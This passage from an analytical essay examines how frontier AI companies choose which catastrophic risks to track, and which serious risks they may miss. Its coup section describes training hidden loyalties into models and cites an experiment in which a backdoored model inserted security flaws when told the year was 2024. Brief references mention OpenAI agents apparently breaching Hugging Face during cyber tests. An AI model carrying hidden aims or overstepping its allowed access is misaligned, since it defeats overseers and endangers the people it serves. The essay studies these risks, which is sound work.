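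Someone who believes labs chose the categories for their salience could argue that the salience came from conversation rather than recent disasters. A danger that colleagues discuss every week comes to mind easily, whether or not there has been a disaster. The people around the companies' founders are a more likely source of vivid images than films about rogue machines. Many of them had read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) or followed online debates about AI takeover.

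This version of the theory predicts that companies whose founders worried publicly about controlling AI will list the danger and that the others won't. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all had such founders, and all four list self-improvement, loss of control or both. Meta's best-known AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed fears of AI takeover, and Meta lists neither. Microsoft and Amazon don't fit the prediction, because both list automated AI research, although they may have taken it from the others through the Frontier Model Forum.

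Five out of seven is a respectable result for such a simple theory. It suggests that the people involved influenced these categories more than recent news did. It can't show that the founders were biased, since people who had spent years thinking about a danger might have understood it better.

### Mental health tests after the deaths of 2025

Vivid events have had a much clearer effect on OpenAI's tests for ordinary harms. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. It admitted soon afterwards that it had no specific test for this before release. The same month Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, and the company published its plans for helping users in distress the same day, saying recent cases had led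 it to do so earlier than intended.

In October OpenAI added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The safety document for GPT-5.1, released in November, included both additions. OpenAI added these tests within months of a shocking event that resembled what they measure, which is almost exactly what the vivid-events view predicts.

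The deaths were probably one of several causes of the change. OpenAI was already studying the subject, and its April 2025 framework mentions research on how models affect users' emotional well-being. California had also passed a law on companion chatbots two weeks before the October announcement, and the lawsuits gave the company a financial reason to act. OpenAI's own data suggested a large problem, too. It estimated that each week 0.15% of its about 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning. Many of them would have been in distress without a chatbot, so the figure measures how often the model needs to respond well, not how much harm it does.

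A shocking event turned work in progress into a rule, as had happened at Love Canal and in Alaska. The event was also evidence about the company's own product, as the Hugging Face breach was.

None of this reached the catastrophic list. OpenAI put the new tests among its ordinary safety checks and left its tracked categories unchanged. Anthropic likewise deals with suicide, self-harm and the encouragement of users' delusions in its general safeguards research, outside its policy for catastrophic risks. An event can change an ordinary safety test quickly because no set criteria have to be met first. To get onto OpenAI's catastrophic list, a harm has to satisfy all five criteria, and deaths that happen one at a time don't meet the threshold for severity or speed. The criteria therefore seem to keep recent news from changing the list, though they may keep out other things too.

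### Scoring the explanations

The table lists governments and ease of measurement as separate explanations because they often predict different decisions. "Yes" means that the explanation gave a good reason to expect the decision, and "no" means that it gave no good reason or a reason to expect the opposite. Threat modelling never gets a "no", but some of its marks are weak evidence because it can explain both OpenAI's removal of persuasion and Google DeepMind's addition of manipulation. Its best results are on nuclear weapons and self-improvement, where it made a definite prediction and the vivid-events view predicted the opposite.

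| Decision | Threat modelling | Vivid events | Governments | Ease of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic drop their nuclear thresholds | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI lists persuasion in 2023 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| OpenAI removes persuasion in 2025 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Google DeepMind adds manipulation in 2025 | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Companies list self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
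| Companies list loss of control | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI adds mental health tests, outside its catastrophic list | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

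## Serious risks that the selection may miss

OpenAI's criteria kept the deaths of 2025 off its catastrophic list, and they may also keep off other dangers that belong there. Comparing the companies' lists with a ranking by people outside the teams that wrote them suggests several omissions. The lack of a recent disaster explains only some of these.

### A ranking by 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

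For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level seemed over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparably grave but harder to count, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under the first assumption.

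| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic efforts | On the companies' lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Mostly |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Mostly |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | Partly, at Anthropic |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | No |

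Nearly everything in the companies' frameworks falls under "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks," which have the highest chances of catastrophe of the five risks. But the experts rated three other risks about as severe.

Two of those three are easy to explain. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead. It makes other harms more likely, but no test of a model could detect it, so companies have to deal with it in other ways. Anthropic has commitments that depend on what its competitors do, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would limit the speed of AI development. "False information" means mistakes that models spread unintentionally, which companies treat as an ordinary reliability problem. Power centralization is harder to set aside, because a model's abilities could contribute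 to it directly.

I would be wary of the exact numbers, as Saeri and colleagues are themselves.

 The average severities are too close together for their order to mean much. The probabilities also look high. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

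1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask for a combined estimate and the risks are probably correlated. But if 85% seems implausible, that is some reason to doubt the individual figures too. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records.

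Salience may also affect the experts' judgments. When all of them chose their top three concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience might explain the difference. They also note that the levels of harm were easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change, which could have lowered slow harms in the ranking.

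The study's categories are too broad to show which specific risks labs may be missing. For example, its definition of power centralization includes ordinary inequality, so 18% is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. Five narrower dangers make better test cases.

### Coups with the help of AI

Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. The hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could replace the people whose refusal can now stop a coup. A head of state might deploy military systems that obey no one else. An insider at an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into models that the army and civil service later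 use. Or a small group might keep the most capable models to itself and use them for planning and hacking.

The best evidence concerns hidden loyalties. In an experiment published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can hide an aim in a model, though a coup would require a far more complicated aim.

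The main objection is that coups need physical force, which a model can't supply by itself, and armies still consist mostly of people. The danger therefore depends on governments handing a good deal of military or police work to machines, and they might build in protections as they do so.

Of the five dangers, an AI-assisted coup comes closest to meeting the companies' own criteria, yet it is missing from their lists. It is plausible, severe and new, and a dictator with a loyal automated army could be almost impossible to remove. It clearly fails only one of OpenAI's five criteria, measurability, because there is no accepted test for the risk. There is also no past case to make it memorable. Uplift trials with novices would be of little use, since the most likely culprits are heads of government and people inside AI companies.

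Anthropic covers part of this. Its threshold for automated research mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", and for models beyond that threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. These controls would protect against a coup from inside an AI company, but they are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to meet alone. The phrase about the balance of power also seems to concern rivalry between countries more than a seizure of power within one, and for now the company tests only for automated AI research.

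Anthropic's plan includes keeping logs of all critical AI development and searching them for worrying behaviour by staff. Its August 2026 Risk Report argues that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", which presumably includes hidden loyalties, is low. Anthropic's treatment of insiders has changed since May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard was meant to stop.

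### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. This differs from what the frameworks call loss of control, because every AI system might do exactly what its owner wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people's contributions, and Saeri and colleagues describe the same mechanism. Economies and governments depend on human work, thought and consent, so people can put pressure on them by striking, shopping elsewhere or voting. That pressure may weaken if AI replaces much of what people contribute.

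Suppose, with invented numbers, that institutions hand over to AI each year a tenth of the decisions that people still make. The share left to people after n years is

0.9ⁿ

which is 35% after ten years and 12% after twenty. Nothing dramatic happens in any one year, and a comparison between a new model and last year's would detect only a small step.

Oil-rich states provide the best evidence, though it is indirect. Governments that depend on oil revenue tend to be less democratic, and a common explanation is that rulers who don't need to tax their citizens can ignore them. Political scientists dispute how strong this effect is. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so good institutions can apparently survive such a change.

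Norway also illustrates the main objection, that voters and owners can take decisions back if they dislike the results. Industrial machines replaced a huge amount of human labour, and in many countries ordinary people gained political power over the same period. The objection is a good one for the early years of the process, but it is less convincing for the later years, when people would have already lost the influence they need to regain control.

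The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) has a chapter on risks to human autonomy, so the subject is not obscure. The labs' frameworks leave it out because these risks develop slowly. Such risks would also be very hard to test for.

### How the speed criterion excludes slow harms

OpenAI's speed criterion requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, so a slow harm meets it only if it is irremediable. Most slow harms can be remedied at first and would meet the criterion only once no remedy is feasible. By then, the company has lost its best chance to prevent them.

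Leaded petrol would fail OpenAI's criterion however much news coverage it received, because it harmed people slowly and governments could ban it. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. The United Nations estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

Defenders of the criterion usually argue that a company can correct a slow harm after release. Leaded petrol also weakens this argument. Scientists warned about it in the 1920s, and although the harm was correctable in principle, removing leaded petrol from the whole world took about a century. Acting on the warnings before its use spread would have been far cheaper.

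Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that organisations normally settle the scope and criteria of risk management before they identify particular risks, and that this first step determines which kinds of impact get attention. If a company decides at the start to count only fast or irreversible harms, its later threat modelling will leave out slow ones, however well it is done. Leaving out slow harms is therefore poor evidence of availability bias, since a company with no memory of any disaster would do the same under that rule.

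### Failures among many AI agents

Companies mostly test one model at a time, but AI agents increasingly interact with each other. Agents that behave acceptably alone might still contribute to a disaster together. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the expert study, defines this risk to include conflict, collusion and cascading failures, in which one breakdown sets off the next.

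Simpler software has already done this. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9% at its lowest point, much of it within minutes, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Economists studying German petrol stations found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted pricing software, which suggests the programs had learned not to undercut each other. The closest example with language models is the breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries.

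However, share prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon in 2010, and exchanges have since added automatic pauses in trading. Higher petrol prices also fall short of a catastrophe. The case for adding this risk to the lists requires a convincing account of how misbehaving agents could cause thousands of deaths, and the most convincing accounts involve cyberattacks or weapons, which the companies already cover.

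The main filter here is that no single model is responsible. If agents from four companies cause a crash together, each of the four models may have passed its own tests. Testing every combination is also impractical, because n agents form

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, or 45 pairs for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. A company can at least test groups of its own agents, and the Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI a good reason to do so.

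### Many services that rely on one model

If hospitals, banks and power companies all build services on the same model, one fault could affect all of them at once. Suppose that ten services each fail on one day in a thousand. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is

0.001¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

so it will effectively never happen. If they all rely on one model and fail only when it does, the chance is 0.001, or about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. A company that measured only how often its model failed would see no difference.

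In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. No language model was involved, but the outage showed what can happen when many organisations depend on one supplier. At the time, two months after the Seoul summit, several companies had promised frameworks but not yet published them. None of the seven companies compared earlier has a category for this kind of failure. If companies simply reacted to recent disasters, at least one of them might have added one.

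Outages might not cause severe harm, because they are usually short and customers can keep a backup. The CrowdStrike failure cost billions of dollars, well below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A shared error of judgement could be worse than an outage, because nobody would notice it immediately. If many banks used one model to assess the same kind of loan, they could all make the same mistake for years.

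The frameworks measure what a model can do, but this danger depends on who relies on the model, which a laboratory test can't reveal. Regulators are better placed to see it. Since January 2025, an EU law has allowed financial supervisors to oversee technology companies that banks critically depend on. Independent lists of risks can also omit it. The first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, had a section titled "Market concentration and single points of failure". Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and it has no section with that title.

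### AI in military and nuclear command

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An AI system that interpreted such data or recommended a response might make a false alarm more persuasive and leave an officer less time to doubt it.

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and a model may behave differently in a game than when advising a general, so the study does little more than justify further tests.

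No government is known to let a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control of that decision. This is the strongest reason for a company to leave nuclear launch decisions off its list of risks, although a model could still persuade the people in control with bad advice. A lack of salience can't explain why companies omit this risk, because few disasters are easier to picture than an accidental nuclear war.

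Much of the information needed for a realistic test of military use is secret, and companies mostly deal with such use through usage rules and contracts. Usage rules are a weaker protection than a threshold. OpenAI deleted a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. Such rules also don't usually specify how reliable a model must be before an army can depend on it. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems might eventually help, because Anthropic says the threshold may one day apply to AI systems inside governments, but it covers sabotage, not ordinary bad advice.

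### Changes to the frameworks in 2026

The main changes of 2026 mostly added detail to existing categories. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework announcement in April 2026 to introduce "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. OpenAI's document for regulators added manipulation and loss of control, which the EU code required. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* focused on isolating models, testing their alignment, monitoring them and preventing misuse. These measures could reduce some of the omitted risks, particularly those involving groups of agents, but they do not make any of those risks a category.

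When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, the July version was still current. Anthropic has also begun to report publicly on some wider concerns in its Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026), which includes stronger democracy and global stability among five goals that the company will assess every year. However, an annual assessment doesn't set conditions for holding a model back.

### The case for a short list

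Some omissions are deliberate, and there is a good argument for them. A company with 60 specialists could assign 20 to each of three categories, or two or three to each of the 24 risks in the expert study. If a credible set of tests takes ten people, splitting the staff across all 24 risks would leave too few people to test any of them credibly. Anthropic defends its own short list similarly.

Safeguards chosen for a short list of risks can also protect against risks that aren't on it. Security that stops terrorists from stealing a model also stops an aspiring dictator. Similarly, Saeri and colleagues write that safeguards applied to the model itself can reduce many risks at once.

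The second part of the argument is that governments are responsible for some of these risks, because an AI company can't write competition law or decide how an army issues orders. Saeri and colleagues agree that safeguards on models can't solve problems caused by market structure. But the typical expert in their study rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks, and gave governments and regulators similar ratings.

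Leaving a risk to governments is also unwise when a government may be the source of it, as with coups and, to some extent, military command. A company that supplies the models may be one of the few organisations able to refuse to help.

The argument for short lists is therefore a convincing reason to limit how many risks a company tests thoroughly, but a much weaker one to limit how many it studies. OpenAI could add AI-assisted coups to its research categories with a few people and some thought, before it had a finished test.

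### Mirror bacteria, a danger without a disaster

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from one form of amino acid and their DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread unchecked and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

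"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" said that the ability to make a mirror cell was probably at least a decade away. It still recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. Some of the scientists who wrote it had been working towards making mirror cells and gave up that goal.

This warning is good, though not perfect, evidence that specialists can identify a catastrophic risk by reasoning forward from a technology, with no accident to prompt them. It came about five years after COVID-19 began, when scientists and funders may have been unusually willing to listen to a warning about infection. But COVID-19 was caused by an ordinary virus, and nobody could have inferred this particular threat from it. Some researchers also consider the danger remote and worry that restrictions will slow useful work on mirror-image drugs.

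Mirror bacteria were also an easier case than the five dangers missing from the companies' lists. The mechanism was specific enough for biologists to check, the harm would be nearly impossible to reverse, and only a few laboratories had to change their plans. A mirror bacterium would probably also fall under Anthropic's existing threshold for novel biological weapons. Gradual loss of human influence has no mechanism that clear, and some of the people who could prevent an AI-assisted coup might benefit from one.

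## Ways to choose risks less dependent on recent events

Governments and engineers had to decide which dangers to prepare for long before AI companies did, and some of their methods could reduce the influence of recent events. Governments use national risk registers to compare very different dangers on the same scales, and engineers use system-theoretic process analysis to look for ways a single system could cause harm, though both methods have failed in instructive ways.

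### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious dangers to the country. To identify risks for the 2023 edition, officials consulted experts across government, universities and industry, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). Each risk then got an owner, usually a government department.

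The risk's owner writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Without this rule, officials might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to a planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how risks are scored. Each risk's owner estimates the chance of the scenario within five years, or within two for deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster. The owner places the chance in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and scores the impact from 1 to 5, considering seven kinds of harm that include deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services. Panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge the scores, and officials plot the results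 on a grid. The 2026 edition has 95 entries. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has a 5% to 25% chance within five years and the highest impact score.

An AI company could put biological weapons, AI-assisted coups and shared outages on a grid like this. Outsiders could then compare the risks it tests for with the ones it doesn't.

Recent events still influence the register. Defence Online (2026) counts seven new risks in this edition. One, "digital resilience failure", draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, and officials revised the entry on national power cuts after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. But new entries must go through the same scoring as old ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that digital resilience failure has a likelihood anywhere from 1% to above 25% and an impact from moderate to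 catastrophic, ranges wide enough to at least make the uncertainty obvious.

The register also covers slow harms. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* describes how officials, after an outside review, separated "chronic" risks such as climate change from sudden emergencies. They assess chronic risks by a different method, and the owner of each sudden risk must explain how chronic risks could make it worse. This is better than OpenAI's speed criterion, which can exclude slow harms.

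However, officials class AI itself as a chronic risk, which suits a gradual loss of human influence much better than a sudden loss of control. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about adding loss of control to the register by pointing to the existing chronic-risk analysis and to a separate AI risk register kept by the science and technology department (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

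### Planning for influenza before 2020

The register's worst failure came in a category that officials had ranked first. From 2005 until COVID-19 arrived, British assessments described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant emergency risk. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* quotes a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, that put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. The 3% figure was based on the three pandemics of the twentieth century, so it was not a reaction to recent news.

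In 2019 UK officials assumed that a new disease other than influenza would kill about 200 people, compared with 820,000 for influenza. They had based the milder scenario only on SARS, a coronavirus whose outbreak in 2002 and 2003 never became a pandemic. COVID-19, another coronavirus, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, at least a thousand times as many as they had assumed.

The health department had made roughly the same mistake as Kates's flood-plain managers, who treated the last flood as the worst one to expect. Its expert committee had said that an event like SARS was likely, but that it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (*Chairs statement M1*, 2024), and that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, a related disease.

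Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that compiled the assessments, told the Inquiry that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more resources than the office had. Anthropic gives much the same reason for keeping its list of risks short. But the missing scenario belonged to a category that already had staff, money and a plan, so adding it should have taken far fewer resources than planning for a new kind of risk.

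Officials also planned mainly to cope with mass illness and gave little thought to stopping the spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* recommends replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios. The Inquiry also wants planners to give less weight to likelihood, since very unlikely events can do enormous damage. That advice is risky on its own, because planners who ignore likelihood can't rule out a scenario that is frightening but far-fetched.

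AI companies could easily repeat the influenza mistake even with biology on their lists. If a company's tests always involve a novice and a contagious virus, it learns little from good results about the risk from an insider or a crop disease.

### System-theoretic process analysis

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed the ideas behind system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in the early 2000s. She argued that accidents can result from interactions between parts that all work as designed. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) applies the four-step method to a backup system that cools used fuel at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland.

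1. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could cause them. At Loviisa the loss was melted fuel, and one hazard was cooling water boiling down to the top of the fuel.
2. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. At Loviisa, operators open valves by hand and gauges show them the water level.
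3. For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks what could go wrong if nobody gives it, if somebody does, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it stops too soon or lasts too long. An operator might connect the pump to the wrong water source, for example.
4. The analyst works out why that could happen. Perhaps the operator followed the wrong procedure and chose a tank that was already empty.

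This analysis doesn't require a past accident, because the questions come from the diagram. The analyst has to consider a late command even if nobody can remember one causing harm. An analyst studying OpenAI's cyber tests in early 2026 would have had to ask what could happen if staff failed to stop a test when they should. The diagram might also have shown that information about the agents' behaviour wasn't reaching the people in charge, though these problems are easier to see in hindsight.

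At Loviisa, STPA identified all 40 component failures in the plant's existing risk model and described human errors in more detail than the model did. But Koivisto judged the benefit small compared with the extra time, and STPA has no built-in way to rank the many scenarios it produces.

The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, had a better experience with STPA. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that staff in seminars and workshops used it to find real design flaws that teams using older methods had overlooked. Thomas co-wrote the method's handbook, so this wasn't a neutral test. The staff also noted that the quality of an analysis depends on the analysts' competence.

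STPA doesn't find every hazard either. Software engineers analyzed a car's collision-avoidance system with both STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method of working out how each component could fail. Of the 30 hazards identified, both methods found 13, STPA alone found 9, and FMEA alone found 8.

STPA's biggest limitation for choosing risks, though, is that the analyst must first decide which losses matter. If a company names only mass deaths, the analysis may be careful, but it will leave out other losses. STPA is therefore better suited to finding unfamiliar ways a harm could happen than to identifying which harms to consider.

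### Trials of hazard analysis on AI

Researchers have tried STPA on several AI systems. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) uses both STPA and FMEA to examine how companies develop and use text-to-image models. For the stage where a company prepares training data, it lists 22 potentially unsafe actions found with STPA and 22 possible failures found with FMEA. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

With both methods, the researchers found a problem they had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its requirements too late for the product team to use them. The trial had no independent list of hazards for comparison, so it can't show how many hazards both methods missed.

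In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on a system that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies, another that sets insulin doses, and image generators for artists. The steps carried over but had to be adapted for models whose workings are hard to inspect. STPA's diagrams can't settle which effects of AI count as harm, and the researchers point out that people often disagree about this, whereas everyone agrees that a crashing aeroplane is unsafe.

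*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports the trial closest to the companies' frameworks. Mylius applied STPA to a published outline of a safety argument for controlling an AI system and found that it could identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He recommends it as a supplement to capability thresholds and model evaluations.

AI may reduce the labour of STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to help write STPA analyses. Its developers also ran STPA on the tool itself and found new hazards, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that goes out before anyone has fixed its errors.

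### Proposals for AI companies

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the basis for SaferAI's benchmark, proposes that companies start with existing taxonomies of AI risks. A company would exclude a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would document its reasons. At present, a company can omit a risk without explaining why.

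A rule that lets companies exclude a risk only when scientists agree it is negligible is probably too strict, because scientists seldom agree on that about speculative dangers. A company that followed the rule literally might have to assess dozens of risks. A more practical rule would require companies to publish a reason for every exclusion and allow "we can't yet test this" or "governments are better placed" as reasons. Outsiders could then dispute the reason, and the company could reconsider it on a fixed date.

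Taxonomies also have gaps, and Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that a taxonomy can seem complete when it isn't. Databases of AI incidents may be worse, because many depend on voluntary reports and may record the events that got the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. A company that built its list of risks from such a database could reintroduce the availability heuristic through the data.

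Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming to find risks missing from the literature. Testers look for dangerous behaviour without a list of categories. They might discover that a model can give dangerous help after reading long documents supplied by a user, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. Red teaming should help find surprising abilities, but it would be much less useful for a danger like many hospitals relying on one model, which testers can't observe by questioning the model.

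Campos and colleagues also want experts to connect test results to real harm through Delphi surveys. Experts might be asked which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points. A company could then use that task as a warning sign.

### Quantitative models of AI risk

SaferAI has taken this further by building nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each starts from a simple product:

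expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers break an attack into steps and estimate the chance of success at each one. They first estimate every quantity for attackers without AI, then ask experts how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. A computer simulation combines the answers into a range of possible damage.

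Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. The experts' estimates suggested that AI changes which step is hardest. Without AI, attackers had more trouble gaining extra privileges on a computer than moving through the network, but with the best models of late 2025, moving through the network was harder. A company could use these results to decide which AI skills to test.

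The models have not yet been checked against real incidents, and they assume that defences stay the same as AI improves. The researchers also picked the nine scenarios partly by past frequency, so history still influenced what they modelled.

Systematically estimating the probability of accidents can direct attention away from the most vivid failures even when the numbers are poor, as happened in nuclear power. In 1975 the American nuclear regulator published its first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the figures, and the regulator rejected some of the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with minor events.

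In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions. They recommend using them as one input when setting capability thresholds, and warn that a strict numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

### A ranking before and after a disaster

Even rough numbers can show when a company's judgment of a risk has changed. Suppose a company compares two risks using the invented figures below, and then a disaster resembling risk A fills the news. The disaster provides no evidence about how likely A is, but A now seems 20 times more likely to the company.

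| Risk | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the disaster | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| B | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| A, after the disaster | 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Before the disaster, risk B deserved ten times as much concern as risk A. Afterwards, A appears twice as serious as B, so the company moves its testers to A, even though B is still the more serious risk.

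If the company had recorded its estimate of 1%, a reviewer could ask what evidence justified 20%. Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence required, by dividing the new odds by the old:

(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 25

The evidence would have to be about 25 times as likely if A will happen this year as if it won't. A natural pandemic is much weaker evidence than that, but a break-in by a company's own model might justify a large revision.

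Without a record, staff might sincerely believe they had always been worried. In 1975 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported that people who had predicted the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union later tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened. A dated record prevents this, and it should include the reasons for each estimate. The company should also re-estimate every risk on a fixed schedule, so that a disaster doesn't prompt a review of A alone. If A later drifted back to 1% with no new evidence, that would look like homeowners dropping their flood insurance.

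The record can't show that the first estimates were right, and a figure like "0.1%" makes a guess look like a measurement. If B's true chance could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.5%, its expected toll is between 50 and 5,000 deaths a year, and nobody can be sure that B outranks A.

Using broad bands is more honest, but it can hide important differences. If A and B were accidents, their chances over five years would be about 4.9% and 0.5%, which would put A in a higher band on the British grid. Both would get the top impact score, because their death tolls are far above the register's threshold of 1,000. The grid would therefore place A above B even before the disaster. A company worried about extreme catastrophes would need more impact levels at the top of the scale.

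### Evidence on structured judgement

Structured methods seem to improve ordinary forecasts. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 of 16 comparisons. In a forecasting tournament run for American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, less than an hour of training improved volunteers' accuracy by 6% to 11%. But most of the tournament's questions had answers within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes, which they can't do with a catastrophe expected once in a thousand years.

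In a 2022 tournament on much rarer events, specialists and forecasters with excellent records spent months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. Afterward, the typical AI specialist still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the typical forecaster put it at about 0.4%. The discussion clarified their disagreement but didn't establish who was right.

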